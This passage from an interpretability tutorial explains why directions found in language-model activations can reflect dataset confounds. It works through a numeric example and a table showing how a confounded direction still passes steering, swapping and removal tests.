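Testing on new inputs doesn't catch this, because the learned maps also worked on unseen data. The paper recommends linear maps if there is reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise trading off a map's accuracy against its complexity. Running the same search on an untrained network would show how much of the accuracy comes from the map.

Any structure found in a model's activations, including a clean direction or cluster, may reflect the dataset rather than a variable that the model computes with. Texts differ in topic, source and style, and even a network that merely passes its input along will preserve those differences.

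Intervening on a direction can show that later layers use it, because changing a pattern that later layers don't use will not affect the output. But a direction that affects the output can still reflect correlations in the dataset. If the reviews from one website are angrier than the rest, a "website" direction will partly consist of anger. Adding it makes the output angrier, even if the model has no feature for the website.

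Other controls use shuffled labels or an untrained network. The untrained network's activations should be about as large and varied as the trained network's, or the method may fail on it simply because of those differences. If a direction appears only in the trained network, training helped to create it, though later layers may not use it.

### Confounded directions that pass the tests

Interventions don't remove the need for crossed data, because a confounded direction can still steer the output. In the earlier dataset, the target A moves the activation by (1, 0), the confound B moves it by (0, 3), and B occurs in 90% of texts with A and 10% of texts without it. The difference of means is therefore (1, 2.4). If the output depends only on the first entry, adding this vector still steers the output, even though the second entry comes entirely from B.

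Adding (1, 2.4) raises the first entry by 1, exactly as adding the correct direction would. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a random step of the same length, 2.6, typically changes that entry by about 0.04, so the confounded direction has about 25 times the effect of the random control. Adding the confounded direction may not damage the text, and the change in B can be detected only by measuring B.

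Swapping along the same direction gives the results below. The first entry starts at 1 in every case.

| Features of the altered text | Features of the text supplying the value | First entry after the swap | With the correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Neither | −0.21 | 0 |
| A | Neither | 0.85 | 0 |
| A | B | 1.92 | 0 |
| A | A and B | 2.07 | 1 |

The first row covers 81% of the pairs formed by randomly drawing one text with A and one without it from this dataset. Averaged over all such pairs, the first entry falls from 1 to exactly 0, just as it does when the whole activation is swapped. This has to happen because the difference of means is the average displacement, and swapping along it transfers that average in full. So the direction also passes the check for inflated effects, which compares swapping along the direction with swapping the whole activation.

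Removal can mislead in the same way. Removing the direction from a text with both features lowers the first entry to −0.21, which makes the direction look necessary for A. But removing it from a text with A alone leaves 85% of A's effect.

This also happens in real models. Marks and Tegmark changed LLaMA-2-13B's true-or-false judgments using a direction fitted to likely and unlikely text. Changing a model's behavior as intended therefore doesn't show that a direction isolates one feature. The last two rows of the table do distinguish the directions, because the confounded direction raises A when it should lower A or leave it unchanged. Running those swaps requires texts with B but not A, which researchers can only select if they have already thought of B.
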